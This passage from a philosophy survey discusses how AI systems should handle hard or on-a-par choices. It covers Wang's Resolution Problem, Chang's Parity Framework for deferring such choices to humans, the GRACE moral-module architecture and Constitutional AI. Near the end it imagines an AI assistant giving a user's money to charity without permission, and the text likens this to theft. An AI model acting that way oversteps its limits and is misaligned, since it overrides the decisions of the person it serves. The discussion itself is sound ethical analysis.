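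Even an agent that recognised a hard choice might be unable to resolve it, which Wang calls the Resolution Problem. By resolving a choice, Wang means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as the student might by deciding what sort of person to be. Flipping a coin would produce a decision but not a preference. Wang thinks that resolving a choice requires changing one's own objectives, and that no current AI system does this as freely as people do. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but they follow procedures that humans designed for human purposes.

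It is not clear why this origin should matter so much. Parents, often for their own purposes, also shape how their children will later revise their aims, and we still think those children can make up their own minds. In any case, Wang doubts that we should want machines to be able to change their objectives, since they may change them for the worse.

### Asking a human to decide

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang thinks that machines should recognise hard choices but leave humans to make them. She allows a machine to flip a coin if it does not know which option is better, if the options are incomparable, or if a vague concept leaves the matter open. But if two options are on a par, she thinks that how they compare cannot make a coin flip acceptable.

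Her Parity Framework therefore gives a machine a fourth result when it compares two options, "on a par", besides "better", "worse" and "equal". Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how this could work in recruitment. If two candidates are on a par, the system alerts the hiring committee, whose members decide which values matter most for the appointment. Their decision determines who is hired and changes how the system assesses later candidates. Chang and a team that includes engineers and a logician have been working on simplified versions in a one-year project.

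A human must actually make the commitment because, on Chang's view, the commitment itself creates new reasons. Cheng reports that Chang contrasts committing with drifting. If you commit to Harry, he becomes the best partner for you, but if you merely drift into the relationship, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. A machine might predict that you would commit to Harry, but it would have the wrong values if it treated him as best for you when you had not committed.

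Wang objects that many decisions must be made too quickly for a system to hand them to a person. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be pointless and dangerous. Wang also complains that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, although current AI systems do not respond to reasons. But Chang's system only has to detect which choices are hard for the people it serves, and it can do this without finding them hard itself.

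A more serious worry is fairness. A committee that commits to reliability will hold later applicants to a different standard from earlier ones. That may be acceptable for a firm, which can decide what kind of firm it wants to be, but it is harder to accept in criminal sentencing, another area that concerns Chang. If two sentences are on a par, a defendant should not get the longer one because a judge committed to deterrence the week before, and choosing between them by chance might be fairer.

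The framework also assumes that parity exists. If Dorr and colleagues are right that options are always comparable, no choice is hard in Chang's sense. A system could still usefully point out choices in which it cannot tell which option is better.

### Reasoning from explicit moral reasons

An agent could start from moral reasons instead of adding up rewards. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue that most designs "flatten" moral requirements and practical goals into a single policy, so that nobody can see why the agent acted or challenge its reasons. In their system, GRACE, a moral module determines which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module selects the most effective action within those limits, and a guard blocks anything impermissible.

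The moral module contains rules that link facts to the actions they favour, and an order of priority for some of the rules. Jahn and colleagues imagine an AI therapist with two rules, to protect private information and to follow patients' explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the system does nothing. A human adviser then tells it that it should have reported the danger, so it adds a rule about reporting foreseeable harm, which takes priority over privacy. Next, a patient sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. The new rule conflicts with the rule about patients' wishes, and neither has priority over the other. The moral module therefore permits either response, and the decision-making module chooses between them, perhaps by considering how serious the danger is.

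This design allows moral options, unlike designs that maximise moral reward. But GRACE does not distinguish a real option from a gap in its rules. The therapist may ignore the danger only because nobody has told it how the two rules compare, not because both responses are acceptable. Priorities between rules also do not represent how reasons add up. One student's wish for a meeting may not justify a lecturer's long commute, although five students' wishes do. GRACE would presumably need a separate rule for groups of students.

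Anthropic's Constitutional AI also expresses moral considerations in ordinary language rather than formal rules. It trains a language model to follow a set of principles called a "constitution". Wang points out that the developers still set the balance between different aims when they construct the reward for training. Jahn and colleagues object that the model's reasoning remains a black box. *The Specification Trap* adds that the model must decide in each case which principle takes priority, and that the principles themselves cannot determine this.

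Likewise, a doctor who has to weigh a patient's privacy against the patient's safety cannot find the answer in a code of ethics, but that does not make the decision arbitrary. If reasons have different weights in different contexts, a model that interprets principles case by case may do better than one with a fixed order of rules. But people have to trust such a model's judgement, whereas anyone can read GRACE's rules and see why it permitted an act.

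### Whether a machine has nonmoral reasons of its own

Designs that separate morality from an agent's own goals raise the question of whether a machine has any interests those goals could serve. Knoks and Slavkovik treat reward as self-interest only for illustration. A program that plays Pac-Man presumably does not benefit from a high score. Wang remarks that a language model comparing Lisbon and Barcelona is not hoping for good weather or seafood.

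Wang also argues that current AI systems cannot respond to reasons because they lack intentionality, the capacity for mental states that are about something. Even if this is true, it does not settle whether a machine has interests, since some things are plainly good or bad for a newborn baby, who cannot respond to reasons either.

The answer affects what a machine would be permitted to do. In the case of the burning building, you may stand by because going in would mean severe burns. A robot that cannot suffer lacks this justification. If moral requirements apply to robots at all, it would have to save the child, unless something else counted heavily against going in. The owner might lose an expensive robot, but that would hardly justify leaving the child to die. But if robots did have interests, a value function that ignored those interests would leave out something that matters.

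If current machines have no interests, the nonmoral reasons relevant to their choices are those of the people they serve. Suppose the employee with the pay rise asks an AI assistant to book a holiday. An assistant that ranked the employee's options by moral value alone would send all the money to charity instead. This might be the morally best thing for the employee to do, but if morality permits the employee to keep some, the decision is not the assistant's to make. A human accountant who gave a client's money to an excellent charity without permission would still be stealing.
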